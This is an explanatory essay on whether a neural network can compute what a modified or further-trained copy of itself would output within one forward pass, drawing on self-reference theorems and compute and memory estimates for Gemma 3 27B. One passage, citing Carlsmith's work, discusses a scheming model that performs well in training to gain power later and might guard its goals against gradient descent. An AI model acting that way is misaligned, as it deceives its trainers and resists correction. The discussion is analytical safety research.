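# Can a neural network simulate a modified copy of itself in one forward pass?

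## The argument and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Most networks in use today, including the language models behind chatbots, do a fixed amount of this arithmetic each time they run. Some writers on AI conclude that a network therefore cannot compute, within one run, what it would do if the numbers inside it were different, and is even less able to compute what further training would turn it into. This conclusion bears on an old question in the theory of AI, which is whether a system that changes itself, or that others keep changing, could predict a change well enough to protect its goals from it.

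### A network small enough to work by hand

Networks arrange their arithmetic in layers, each layer taking its numbers from the one before. Consider a network with two inputs, a middle layer of two units, A and B, and one output. Unit A multiplies the first input by 0.5 and the second by 1, then adds the products. Unit B does the same with 1 and −1. A unit whose sum comes out negative passes on zero instead. The output unit multiplies A's result by 3 and B's by −2 and adds. For the input (2, 1):

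- A = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2
- B = 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1
- output = 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4

The six multipliers are the network's weights, which stay the same for every input. The 2 and the 1 that A and B produced are activations, temporary numbers that depend on the input. A forward pass is one run from input to output, through each layer once. The forward pass in this example took six multiplications and three additions, or nine FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The input (200, −7) would also take nine.

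Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. Suppose the correct output for (2, 1) is 3, so the network's output of 4 has an error of 1. The penalty is half the square of this error. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the penalty grows as that weight increases. For the 3 that joins A to the output, the gradient is the error times A's activation, or 1 × 2 = 2. For the 0.5 that joins the first input to A, it is the error times A's weight to the output times the input, or 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of its gradient from each weight. With a step size of 0.01, the 3 becomes 2.98 and the 0.5 becomes 0.44, while A's other input weight becomes 0.97, B's two input weights become 1.04 and −0.98, and the −2 becomes −2.01. A new forward pass on (2, 1) gives about 3.30.

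The next training step starts from the updated weights. The error is now 0.30 and A's activation is 1.85, so the gradient for the weight at 2.98 is about 0.56, down from 2. Each step depends on the weights the previous step produced. The sequence of weight settings is called the training trajectory.

A language model works the same way with billions of weights. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, every layer updates each token's list using that list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. One forward pass yields one token, so a page-long answer takes hundreds of passes with the same weights.

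A longer input takes more total arithmetic because there are more positions to update. The number of layers does not grow with it, as *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) points out, so the number of sequential steps stays constant. According to *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), if a task needs many more steps than the model has layers, a model that answers without intermediate text must either compress the work into those layers or rely on memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, which do not carry over to new cases. Looped transformers, instead of running each layer once, pass the numbers repeatedly through one shared block of layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how a number of loops can replace the same number of written tokens. Even then, a single pass has a limit once the designer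 has set the number of loops.

### The premises

A modified copy of a network has the same architecture as the original (the same layers, connected in the same way) but different weights.

1. In one forward pass a network performs a fixed number of operations in a fixed number of layers.
2. To find what a modified copy would output for some input, the network has to carry out the copy's computation on that input.
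3. The copy is as large as the network, so its computation takes as many operations and as many layers as a whole forward pass.
4. The network needs part of its own pass for other work: reading the question, obtaining the changed weights and doing something with the result.
5. Therefore the network cannot find, in one forward pass, what a modified copy would output.
6. To find what it would output after a course of training, the network would first have to compute the trained weights. Every training step takes at least a forward pass and the calculation of a gradient. Therefore the network cannot find this in one forward pass either.

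The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because a whole pass plus something extra does not fit into one pass. The limit on a pass comes from how engineers build these systems, and the copy is the same size by definition. The claim that other work uses up part of the pass seems uncontroversial, although how much it uses depends on what one counts. The argument depends mostly on the claim that finding a copy's output requires carrying out the copy's computation. If the network can find that output with less computation, the conclusion does not follow.

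Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) come close to this argument in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They ask what an AI system would need in order to keep improving itself without outside help, and they find that today's language models fall short in three ways. First, there is no established evidence that a deployed model can read or control its own weights, and the weights are orders of magnitude larger than the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They conclude from this lack of access that a system which cannot build a faithful model of itself "cannot predict the algorithmic consequences of its own modifications". Second, a single pass lies within TC0, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relies on the same limit. Third, a model's report that it is unsure of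 an answer may only repeat the way its training text expresses doubt, without any internal check.

That last step is too quick, because a system without a faithful self-model cannot compute the consequences exactly but may still get many of them right using an unfaithful one. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this later, when they report a proposal that useful self-modelling could work at a coarser level than the weights. They reasonably worry that changes based on a coarse self-model can go wrong in whatever the model leaves out. Their definition of true introspection is also stricter than the argument needs. It requires a system to run a model of its own self-modelling to any depth of nesting, whereas forecasting the behaviour of one modified copy requires only a single level. They also present their claim that current architectures fall short as an assessment, not as a consequence of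 the theorem about self-referring programs on which they build.

### Older forms of the thought

The idea is older than today's language models. The best-known version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's series on agents that are part of the world they act in, says that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". Because such an agent is part of its environment, it would have to model itself in every detail to model the environment in every detail, and that self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

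The remark is about storage, and it depends on the words "in every detail". Demski and Garrabrant go on to describe an agent that is smaller than its world and still has the right account of it. The agent knows the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but can work out what follows from them only very roughly. Their name for this kind of ignorance is logical uncertainty: being unsure what follows from things one already knows. A network's training gives a clear case. "Start from these weights, take these examples in this order, use a step size of 0.01 and stop after ten thousand steps" is a short instruction to anyone who has the weights and the examples, and it fixes the final network completely. All the arithmetic is still to be done. So a network could lack the room to store a description of the changed network, or it could have the description and lack the means to work out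 what it implies. These are different failures, and a remedy for one need not help with the other. (Whether self-reference leads to contradiction, the subject of what logicians call diagonal arguments, is a further question that has little to do with size.)

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, a short 2014 paper by Hibbard, is about computation rather than storage. It considers an agent that looks for the most probable program to explain everything it has observed, then rates each possible action by looking ahead through possible futures. The computation needed to find that program grows exponentially with the length of the agent's history, so a real agent has to approximate. More computing power would improve the approximations, which gives the agent a reason to acquire more. But the agent cannot judge this benefit by looking ahead, because it cannot use its limited resources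 to compute what it would compute with greater ones.

This point changes in two ways when it is applied to a network instead of Hibbard's agent. His agent tries to predict a bigger machine, so it clearly lacks the capacity. A modified copy is the same size as the original, so the original falls short only by the capacity it needs for its other work. The time limit also differs. A slow computer can imitate a fast one given long enough, and Hibbard rules this out because the agent has to keep up with its environment. In a single forward pass, the network's architecture sets the time limit, since the pass ends after the last layer whether or not the work is finished.

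### Three networks to ask about

Writers often speak of a network "simulating itself" without saying whether they mean the network as it is, with changed weights, or after some described training.

An unmodified network might be asked whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel. The weights that would produce the answer are already in use, and the riddle is already in the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how a model could answer such questions correctly by self-simulation, in which it internally computes the response it would give and then reads off the relevant property. The only extra computation is the reading-off. The argument is therefore weak when the network simulates its unmodified self, at least where the answer depends on the next token alone. It is somewhat stronger when the question concerns the tenth word, because the model would normally need ten or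 more passes to reach that word.

The situation is different when the weights change. Raising the 0.5 in the small network to 1 changes unit A's result from 2 to 3 and the output from 4 to 7. The original network cannot arrive at 7 because its own weights give 4, and the new weight cannot enter as data because the numbers 2 and 1 already occupy both inputs. A language model has far more room in its input, which could include a sentence describing one altered weight or a rule such as "halve every weight in the tenth layer". A list of billions of new values would be much harder to fit. People also describe changes by their effects, as in "a version of you that refuses more often". Such a description is easy to state, but it already contains part of the prediction.

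When the modified copy is the network as it would be after further training, nobody supplies the new weights. The network has only a description of the training, perhaps a set of examples and a rule for scoring its answers, and would have to work out the weights from that before it could start on the question. The same difficulty comes up in debates over whether a network could influence its own training. Sceptics object that the network would have to compute its own gradient, because nothing less would give it the information. Others reply that predicting how a protein folds without simulating the physics once seemed just as far-fetched.

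Evidence about one of these targets is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that accurately forecasts the answers it gives with its present weights may still be unable to forecast the answers of a version with different weights.

### Simulating and predicting

Simulating a network means carrying out its computation, exactly or to a stated precision. Predicting a network means stating its output, or something about its output, by any method. Simulation is therefore one way to predict a network, though many predictions are made without it.

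The small network shows the gap. If any number w replaces the 3 that joins A to the output, the output for the input (2, 1) is 2w − 2, which is positive whenever w is greater than 1. This formula gives the sign of the output for all of the infinitely many copies that differ from the original only in this weight, without running any of them. The exact output also takes little computation here, because A and B don't change and only the last three operations need repeating. Changing a weight in the first layer means repeating more operations. If all six weights change, no such shortcut remains for the exact output, though the sign may still be easy to guess if the changes are small.

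The definition of the output matters as much as the method of computing it. A language model's exact output is a probability for each of many thousands of tokens, but a person asking about a modified copy usually wants to know only whether it would refuse a particular request, or whether it would choose option A or option B. Each of these is a single property of behaviour that many different sets of weights share.

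Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *Me, Myself, and π*. They write π(a|s) for the model's policy, meaning the probability of each next word a given the text so far, s. If f is a function of the policy and the text, such as "the second word of the reply", a model is f-introspective if it can directly compute f(π(a|s), s) with high accuracy. They call this policy introspection. In what they call mechanistic introspection, f also takes the weights, θ, so the model must compute f(θ, π(a|s), s). This covers questions about internal activations and circuits. The output of a copy with altered weights depends on those weights, so computing it exactly belongs under mechanistic introspection. Naphade and colleagues tested only policy introspection and left the mechanistic kind to future work, citing their computing budget and describing the ability as very limited even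 in large models. In their tests, they also forbade the model to reason in writing before it answered, because a model that writes out its reply is simply running itself.

Predictions that take little compute can be wrong. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. The paper's remedy is to let a model send the alternative prompt to its own API, the interface through which other programs use it, and read the reply. The API call runs the model again on the alternative prompt, so the model no longer has to predict its decision. This is simulation in the strict sense, and it takes place outside the original forward pass. Both runs use the same weights, so someone would have to build a modified copy before simulating it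 this way.

Hibbard used prediction to get around his own obstacle. His revised agent looks ahead only to its next action. It records how well its past actions turned out, treats those scores as further observations, and learns a model that predicts the score of any possible next action, including actions that would increase its computing power. In his chess example, a program's playing strength is approximately related to how many moves ahead it searches, so a programmer can estimate how strong an improved program will be before building it. The estimate does not include any of the moves the improved program would play, because a programmer who could work those out would already have a program of that strength.

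### What depends on the answer

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask in *Embedded Agency* how an AI system that can improve itself can be sure that it will not alter its original goals in undesirable ways. Theorists have proved some reassuring results that depend on the agent's foresight. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard treats a policy as something that returns, at each moment, an action and the policy to follow from then on. The agent rates its options with its present utility function, which measures how good an outcome is. Hibbard proves that such an agent will not choose to change its utility function. But to rate a successor policy, the agent needs to know what that policy would lead to.

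Everitt and colleagues reached a similar result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They found that an agent will leave its goals alone if it takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function. They assumed that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do, and they say that a more applicable theory should have the agent learn this instead. The assumption matters because the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent but not for one whose rationality is limited, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020).

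If a network cannot foresee at all what a change to its weights would do, these theorems do not apply when it must decide within one pass. But an agent guarding its goals only needs to know whether the modified copy would still pursue them, not the copy's exact output. The argument is weakest for behavioural properties like this one. Still, this property is hard to predict because it concerns conduct across many situations, some of which have not come up yet.

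The same uncertainty appears in work on whether AI systems might deceive their trainers. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers whether a model might perform well in training in order to gain power later, and asks in passing whether such a model could use introspection to guard its goals against training. He guesses that this would be pretty hard, at least for models that are not wildly superhuman. The model would need some access to its own goals, and would plausibly have to be sensitive to tiny changes in them, because gradient descent works through tiny changes to the weights. Carlsmith leaves the question open, but asks anyone whose concern about scheming depends on such methods to say so clearly and give proportionate attention to whether they could work.

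## What self-reference rules out and what it allows

The small network from the previous section can simulate its unmodified self exactly if it has a third input. The user sets this input to 1 to ask what the network would output for the other two numbers, and to 0 to ask for the output itself. If the weights from the new input to units A and B are zero, the network outputs 4 for (2, 1) either way. When the third input is 1, that 4 is an exact forecast of the network's own output. The only extra computation is a few multiplications by zero and additions of the result.

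Asking a language model "What would you answer to this riddle?" gives it a different text from the riddle alone, and the extra words change its activations. The model predicts its own answer correctly if it gives the same answer to both texts, which it may or may not have learned to do.

The network needs extra computation when it must work out something further from its answer. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output would be greater than 3. The 4 appears only at the output unit, and no later unit can compare it with 3. An engineer could add one, but that takes another layer and a few more operations. A deep network may compute its answer some layers before the end, which leaves room for a small calculation like this. A question about other weights requires much more extra computation, because running the network as usual no longer gives the answer.

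### The regress and the quine

One objection to a complete self-model is its size. An older one is that it leads to an infinite regress. The model is part of the system, so it would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. A perfectly detailed map of a country, spread out on the ground there, would likewise have to show itself.

Computer programs avoid this regress with a trick. Consider the instruction:

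> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries out the instruction prints all of it, including the quotation. The quoted words describe only half of the text, but the reader can produce the other half by following them. The same words are used first as an instruction and then as the text it applies to, so the copy doesn't need a smaller copy inside it. A program that prints its own text in this way is called a quine.

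Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalizes the trick. Kleene proved that for any computation that takes a program's description and some input, there is a program that performs that computation on its own description. Such a program could count its own instructions, or write out a copy of itself with the seventh instruction changed. Self-reference therefore does not prevent a program from obtaining the full description of a modified copy. Demski and Garrabrant use the same device to write an agent and its universe as two programs that refer to each other.

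Hartley Rogers gave a related version, which states that any mechanical rule for altering every program leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. That program could predict its modified copy without extra computation by running as usual. But the theorem guarantees only that such a program exists for each rule, so it doesn't establish whether a particular program can predict the effect of a particular change to itself.

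These results apply only partly to networks. Kleene's programs have as much working memory as they need, whereas a network's is fixed. A quine also reproduces a program's text, not its state at a given moment. A network's architecture and weights correspond to the text, and its activations correspond to the state. Later layers can use many of the activations directly. If the network had to keep a separate record of all its activations among those same activations, the regress would be an obstacle, because the record would need recording too.

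### Having a description and following it

Suppose a program starts with a digit, replaces it with the last digit of its square a thousand times, and outputs the final digit. Its modified copy adds 1 before each squaring. The program can write out the copy's instructions immediately. But if it has time for only 1,050 rounds and needs 1,000 of them for its own answer, it cannot follow the copy's instructions to the end.

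This example happens to have a shortcut. Starting from 2, the copy produces 9, 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and then 9 again, so the digits repeat every six rounds. Dividing 1,000 by 6 leaves a remainder of 4, so the thousandth digit is the same as the fourth, which is 4. The program has time to simulate seven rounds and do one division, so it can find the answer without simulating all thousand rounds.

How often such shortcuts exist is the main question about the premise that finding a copy's output requires carrying out the copy's computation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast such processes with the orbit of a gas planet, which Kepler's laws approximate well without any account of the planet's molecules. They conjecture that a universal computer, which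 can reproduce any program's output from the program's description, can reproduce most programs' outputs only by some form of step-by-step simulation. The universal machines in standard textbooks work this way, but no one has proved that all universal machines must, and Krumm and Müller report that the conjecture is hard even to state formally in a satisfactory way.

The premise is therefore unproved in general, and the conjecture, even if true, would not establish it for networks. The conjecture allows exceptions, which may differ from one universal machine to another. It also concerns machines that reproduce every program's output exactly, not predictions of a single property of behaviour.

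### The diagonal argument

Some predictions provably fail, whatever the truth about shortcuts. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, sets out the proof for what he calls deciders, which are programs that answer yes or no to numbered questions. Each has a time limit, and silence at the limit counts as no. (His example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee in time.) Number the deciders too, and write their answers in a table that begins like this:

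| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **yes** |

1. Suppose that a program, the predictor, can fill in any cell of the table correctly within the time limit.
2. Build another program, the contrarian. Given question k, it uses the predictor to find what decider k answers to question k, then gives the opposite answer. For the cells above it answers no, yes, no.
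3. The contrarian does little more than run the predictor, so it also meets the time limit. It is therefore one of the deciders and has a row of its own, say row 50.
4. Given question 50, the contrarian finds out what decider 50 answers to question 50. That is its own answer, and it gives the opposite. This is a contradiction.
5. So no such predictor exists. A program that fills in every cell correctly must sometimes take longer than the limit.

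Step 3 is looser here than in a full proof, which has to count the extra time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns did this in 1965 when they proved that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. How much more time they need depends on the type of machine. For the usual theoretical model, the time limit has to grow by slightly more than a logarithmic factor.

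Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". This fits a network that answers a question about itself by running as usual, since it is simply being itself. But he also writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as we use to make them. The proof doesn't support "on average", because it shows only that a fully general predictor is sometimes slow, not how often.

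The theorem also concerns an infinite list of programs and questions of unlimited length. A single network with a bounded input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so a large enough table could hold all its answers. The theorem therefore does not directly limit any single network, although the same trick does produce a limit for one.

The final layer of a language model has a set of weights for each token. Swapping the sets for "yes" and "no" produces a modified copy that says yes exactly when the original says no, provided that the software always picks the likelier word. Suppose the original is asked, "Would the copy answer yes to this very question?" Given the same text, the copy gives the opposite answer, so the original is wrong whichever answer it gives. More computation in the forward pass, such as extra layers, would not help, because the copy would have it too. This limit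 is strict but very narrow. The original can predict the copy's answer to "Is Paris the capital of France?" by reversing its own answer.

### Forecasts that reach their subject

Lloyd presents his proof as a precise form of earlier suggestions by Karl Popper and Donald MacKay. Popper argued in 1950 that a system cannot predict all of its own future behaviour. He drew on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. MacKay's 1960 argument concerns a scientist who observes a woman's brain and works out what she is about to choose. If she came to believe the forecast, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist observed. The forecast may be correct for the scientist, but she has no reason to accept it as settled before she makes up her mind.

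Something similar happens when a user tells a network what it is going to answer. The weights stay the same, but adding the forecast to the prompt changes the activations, so a forecast that was right for the old prompt may be wrong for the new one.

The paradox of predictability, which Takács traces to Popper's papers, does not show that scientific determinism contradicts itself, though Takács concludes that it does. A program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit is completely deterministic, and an onlooker who sees the input can always predict the output. A forecast of the output must fail only if the program receives that forecast as its input.

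The diagonal argument thus applies only if the system is free to contradict the forecast and the predictor is required to be right on every input. Allowing some errors makes a large difference because, as Lloyd notes, any given method of prediction must sometimes fail, but better methods can keep lowering the failure rate. For years, Lloyd studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, felt he might order anything, and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. She did not simulate his deliberation, and doing so would not have helped her.

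Self-prediction is also possible when the system does not try to contradict the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if the system behaves as predicted after receiving it. The online essay *Fixed points and free will* starts from the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that if anyone tells him whether he will raise his arm, he can do the opposite. He can do this with yes-or-no forecasts, and so can the digit-reversing program. But suppose the forecast is a probability, and a system told that its probability of saying yes is p then says yes with probability 0.9 − 0.5p. If it hears 20%, it says yes 80% of the time. If it hears 60%, it says yes 60% of the time, and the forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast whenever the response changes continuously with the forecast probabilities.

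The discussion below the essay shows that continuity is a strong condition. A system can make every forecast inaccurate by changing its choice abruptly. It picks the other option whenever the forecast gives one option at least 75%, and otherwise always picks the same one. One commenter adds that a consistent forecast of 50–50 doesn't help predict which option the system will take. Language models may not meet the condition either, since they receive a forecast as text, and "60%" and "61%" are different strings of tokens. On most questions, though, a model has no reason to work against the forecast, and an agent that wants to know whether a change would damage its goals has good reason to get the forecast right.

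A forecast can be consistent and still not be useful. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants as much money as possible and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five brings more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. With enough time to search, it proves that taking the five brings $5 and taking the ten brings nothing, so it takes the five.

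The proof is valid. The agent takes the five, so the statement that it takes the ten is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything. The proof exists because of Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here P is the statement about what the two bills bring. A proof of P would make the agent take the five, which would make P true. The agent predicts its own choice correctly but still gets five dollars less than it could have, because knowing its choice makes its reasoning about the alternative unreliable.

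### A limit on self-observation

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, use physics to derive a different limit. They treat any system as something that exchanges a fixed number of bits with its environment across a boundary. To interpret those bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, much as measuring a length requires a metre stick, and that standard must consist of the system's own parts. They prove that a system cannot use a standard to determine how large that standard's machinery is or what function from inputs to outputs it computes. The system also cannot use that standard to determine these properties of any other standard, inside or outside the system.

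The proof works by counting bits. A standard that reads m bits generally needs more than m two-state parts. In the simplest case that Fields and colleagues consider, a kind of decision tree, the number of parts grows as m² log₂ m. When m is 8, this comes to 192, so the standard cannot inspect all of its own parts.

But eight bits are enough to write down the number 192. The system can't establish the number by observation, but it could still hold the right number if it got it some other way. A quine, for example, has its own full description without having observed itself. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have and use models of themselves. They conclude that a system cannot build such a model from its own observations or test it against them, so the model remains a rule of thumb that the system learns under supervision from its environment and can never complete.

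Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for telling from a program's text what function the program computes. The theorem is less restrictive for neural networks because it covers arbitrary programs, including ones that run forever, whereas a forward pass always ends. Anyone with the weights and enough time can find a network's output for any given input by running it.

Fields and colleagues also apply their theorem to a network in training. They conclude that no part of the network has access to the weights as a whole, because only later units can use a unit's activation and only a connection can use its own weight. This describes the wiring accurately, but activations carry information about weights. When the small network receives the input (1, 0), unit A passes on 0.5, which is its weight for the first input. Later units can therefore receive the value of a weight, although a network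 with many more weights than activations could not pass on all its weights independently at once.

Their claim that a network cannot represent whether it is in training or in use is harder to accept. They argue that a signal announcing the switch would not help, because its value would be constant within each mode. But a signal that is 1 in training and 0 in use differs between the modes, so any unit that reads it can respond differently in each. By the paper's own account, a unit's activation represents the input that reaches it, so such a unit would represent the mode.

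Their example of self-editing software, in which one module rewrites another, comes closest to the question of modified copies. Fields and colleagues argue that the editing module can never fully determine how a change will affect the other module's behaviour in its environment. They compare the editing module to an engineer who trains a network. The comparison is fair, but engineers do predict many effects of their changes, and they test others by running the changed system. An editing module with a copy of the new code and time to run it could also test the code on any chosen input. It would still lack information about which inputs the environment was going to supply, and the theorem does not address how much computation each trial would take.

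## Counting operations and memory

The number of weights gives a good estimate of what it costs to run a modified copy once. Each weight multiplies one number, and each unit adds up the products it receives. Adding two products takes one addition, while adding 5,376 products takes 5,375, so a wide network performs almost as many additions as multiplications. With N weights, a forward pass therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. (The small network's nine FLOP fall short of 2 × 6 because its sums are so short.)

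Training takes more operations than the forward pass alone, because the backward pass adds two calculations for each weight. In the earlier example, the gradient for the weight of 0.5 was 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying the output's error by the weight of 3 passed it back to unit A, and multiplying the result by the input of 2 gave the gradient. Each calculation takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, and training as a whole takes about 6N.

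*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used these estimates to compare training runs of very different sizes. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same split, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it matrix by matrix. The estimates leave out the step that changes the weights, because it happens once per batch rather than once per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, three times as many as the forward passes on those tokens alone.

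### Gemma 3 27B

Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 27B is a convenient example because its weights and design are public, although *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 25.6 billion weights in the model's layers and 1.4 billion in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. A separate image encoder has another 417 million, which are not used for text input.

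The larger published figure agrees with the dimensions in the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model has 62 layers and represents each token as a list of 5,376 numbers. In every layer, three matrices (rectangular grids of weights) connect that list to 21,504 units and back, which takes 3 × 5,376 × 21,504, or 346.8 million weights. Four smaller matrices for attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, add 66.1 million. The total is 412.9 million weights per layer, or 25.6 billion across all 62 layers.

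With N at 27 billion, a forward pass takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. N includes the token table because the model uses it again at the end to score every token in the vocabulary. Training on a million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the same as three million single-token passes. By the same formula, Google used about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model on 14 trillion tokens, before refining it into a chatbot.

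### Long inputs and short ones

Gemma uses about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to process a 1,000-token prompt, or 5.4 × 10¹⁰ per token. Running a modified copy on a ten-token question would take 5.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, one per cent of the total for the prompt. The premise that the copy needs as many operations as a whole forward pass is therefore true only if the copy's input is as long as the original's. On a short input, the number of operations alone does not rule out a network simulating a modified copy of itself.

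By operation count alone, one forward pass could even simulate a little training. A pass over Gemma's full context window of 131,072 tokens uses as many operations as training on a third as many tokens, about 43,700. Training on a million tokens would take as many operations as 23 such passes, and repeating the original training on 14 trillion tokens would take as many as 320 million passes.

This surplus is smaller in practice than it looks, because each position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the question for the copy is in the last ten tokens of the prompt, the other 990 positions have no access to it. They could put a description of the changed weights into a usable form, but they could not run the copy on the question. Placing the question early and filling the rest of the prompt with padding would make more positions available for the simulation.

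Software also avoids rereading the prompt for every new token. It saves some of each token's activations, called keys and values, in a cache. As How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* describes, it then sends only the newest token through the layers, and attention looks up the rest in the cache. A pass of this kind adds about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, exactly the price of one token of the copy's computation, with nothing left for other work. The original argument holds for the operations of that pass alone, but not for the total including the cached work. (The number of steps that must happen in order is a separate limit.)

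### Attention and experts

The estimate of 2N leaves out the compute attention uses to compare tokens with one another. The lecture slides *COS597A lec1* give this as about 4 × context length × width FLOP per token in each layer. Kaplan and colleagues use half as much, which is the average if each token attends only to earlier ones. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, attention in a typical design takes as much training compute as the rest of the network only when the context length is about eight times the width. For a width of 5,376, that would be about 43,000 tokens.

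Gemma's designers reduced the compute for attention further. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count 52 layers that attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens and 10 global layers that attend to the whole context. For the last token of a full context, attention adds about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to the 5.4 × 10¹⁰ from the weights. If all 62 layers were global, it would add 1.3 × 10¹¹, about two and a half times the FLOP from the weights. Attention lowers the copy's compute relative to that of a long pass of the original, because a copy reading a short question uses almost no compute on attention.

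Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. They replace the largest block in a layer with many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists one such model, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. A forward pass therefore takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, not much more than Gemma's, although the model has 25 times as many weights. A modified copy would need few operations for its size but a very long description. Changes to experts that the copy doesn't use on a given input don't affect its output on that input. However, the copy's choice of experts depends on its own activations, so the original can't reliably determine beforehand which changes it can ignore.

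### Where the changed weights would go

Memory is a harder limit than operations. The weights are fixed during a forward pass, and an ordinary network has no instruction for reading them. A computer program can fetch the number stored at a given address, change it and store it again, whereas a network only multiplies its weights by incoming activations. A suitable input can make a weight show up as an activation, as (1, 0) does in the small network, but this doesn't give the network general access to its weights.

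*Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that trains a smaller transformer within one forward pass. The smaller model's weights have to be among the larger one's activations, because training changes them and the larger model cannot change its own weights while it runs. Otherwise, it would be easier to build them into the larger model's weights. Panigrahi and colleagues put the smaller model's weights in extra positions at the start of the input, where attention can use them.

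Engineers can build a network with the missing instructions for reading and changing its own weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a design for one in the 1990s, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*. Each connection in his network has an address. Some output units select an address, special input units receive the value of the weight there, and other output units can change it. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) describes the address as a binary number. An address for one of Gemma's 27 billion weights would need 35 binary digits, and reading all the weights one by one would take 27 billion lookups.

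Reading the weights would still leave the question of where to put them. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) points out that a square matrix with N rows has N² weights but only N activations. Networks therefore tend to have far less room for temporary numbers than for permanent ones. For Gemma, the figures are:

| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| All weights | 27 billion |
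| Weights in one layer | 413 million |
| One token's list at one layer | 5,376 |
| Lists of all 131,072 tokens at one layer | 705 million |
| Cache for a full context | 5.6 billion |
| The same cache if every layer kept the full context | 33 billion |

At any one layer, a full context has about 1/38 as many activations as the network has weights. Storing one layer of a modified copy would use all the activations in almost 60 per cent of the context, so two layers would not fit.

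The cache looks more promising, though it holds only about a fifth as many numbers as the model has weights. It stores 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, but 52 of Gemma's 62 layers keep only the last 1,024 tokens to save memory. If every layer kept all 131,072 tokens, the cache would be larger than the model. Each layer can also read only its own part of the cache. A global layer's part has 537 million entries, enough for one layer of the copy, whereas a short-range layer's part has 4.2 million, or about one per cent of a layer.

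Lower precision helps a little. Gemma's weights take 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and Google publishes a 4-bit version that takes 14.1 gigabytes. If each 16-bit activation could hold four 4-bit weights, the full cache would fit about 83 per cent of a copy. The network would need extra operations to unpack the weights and would have no memory left for the question.

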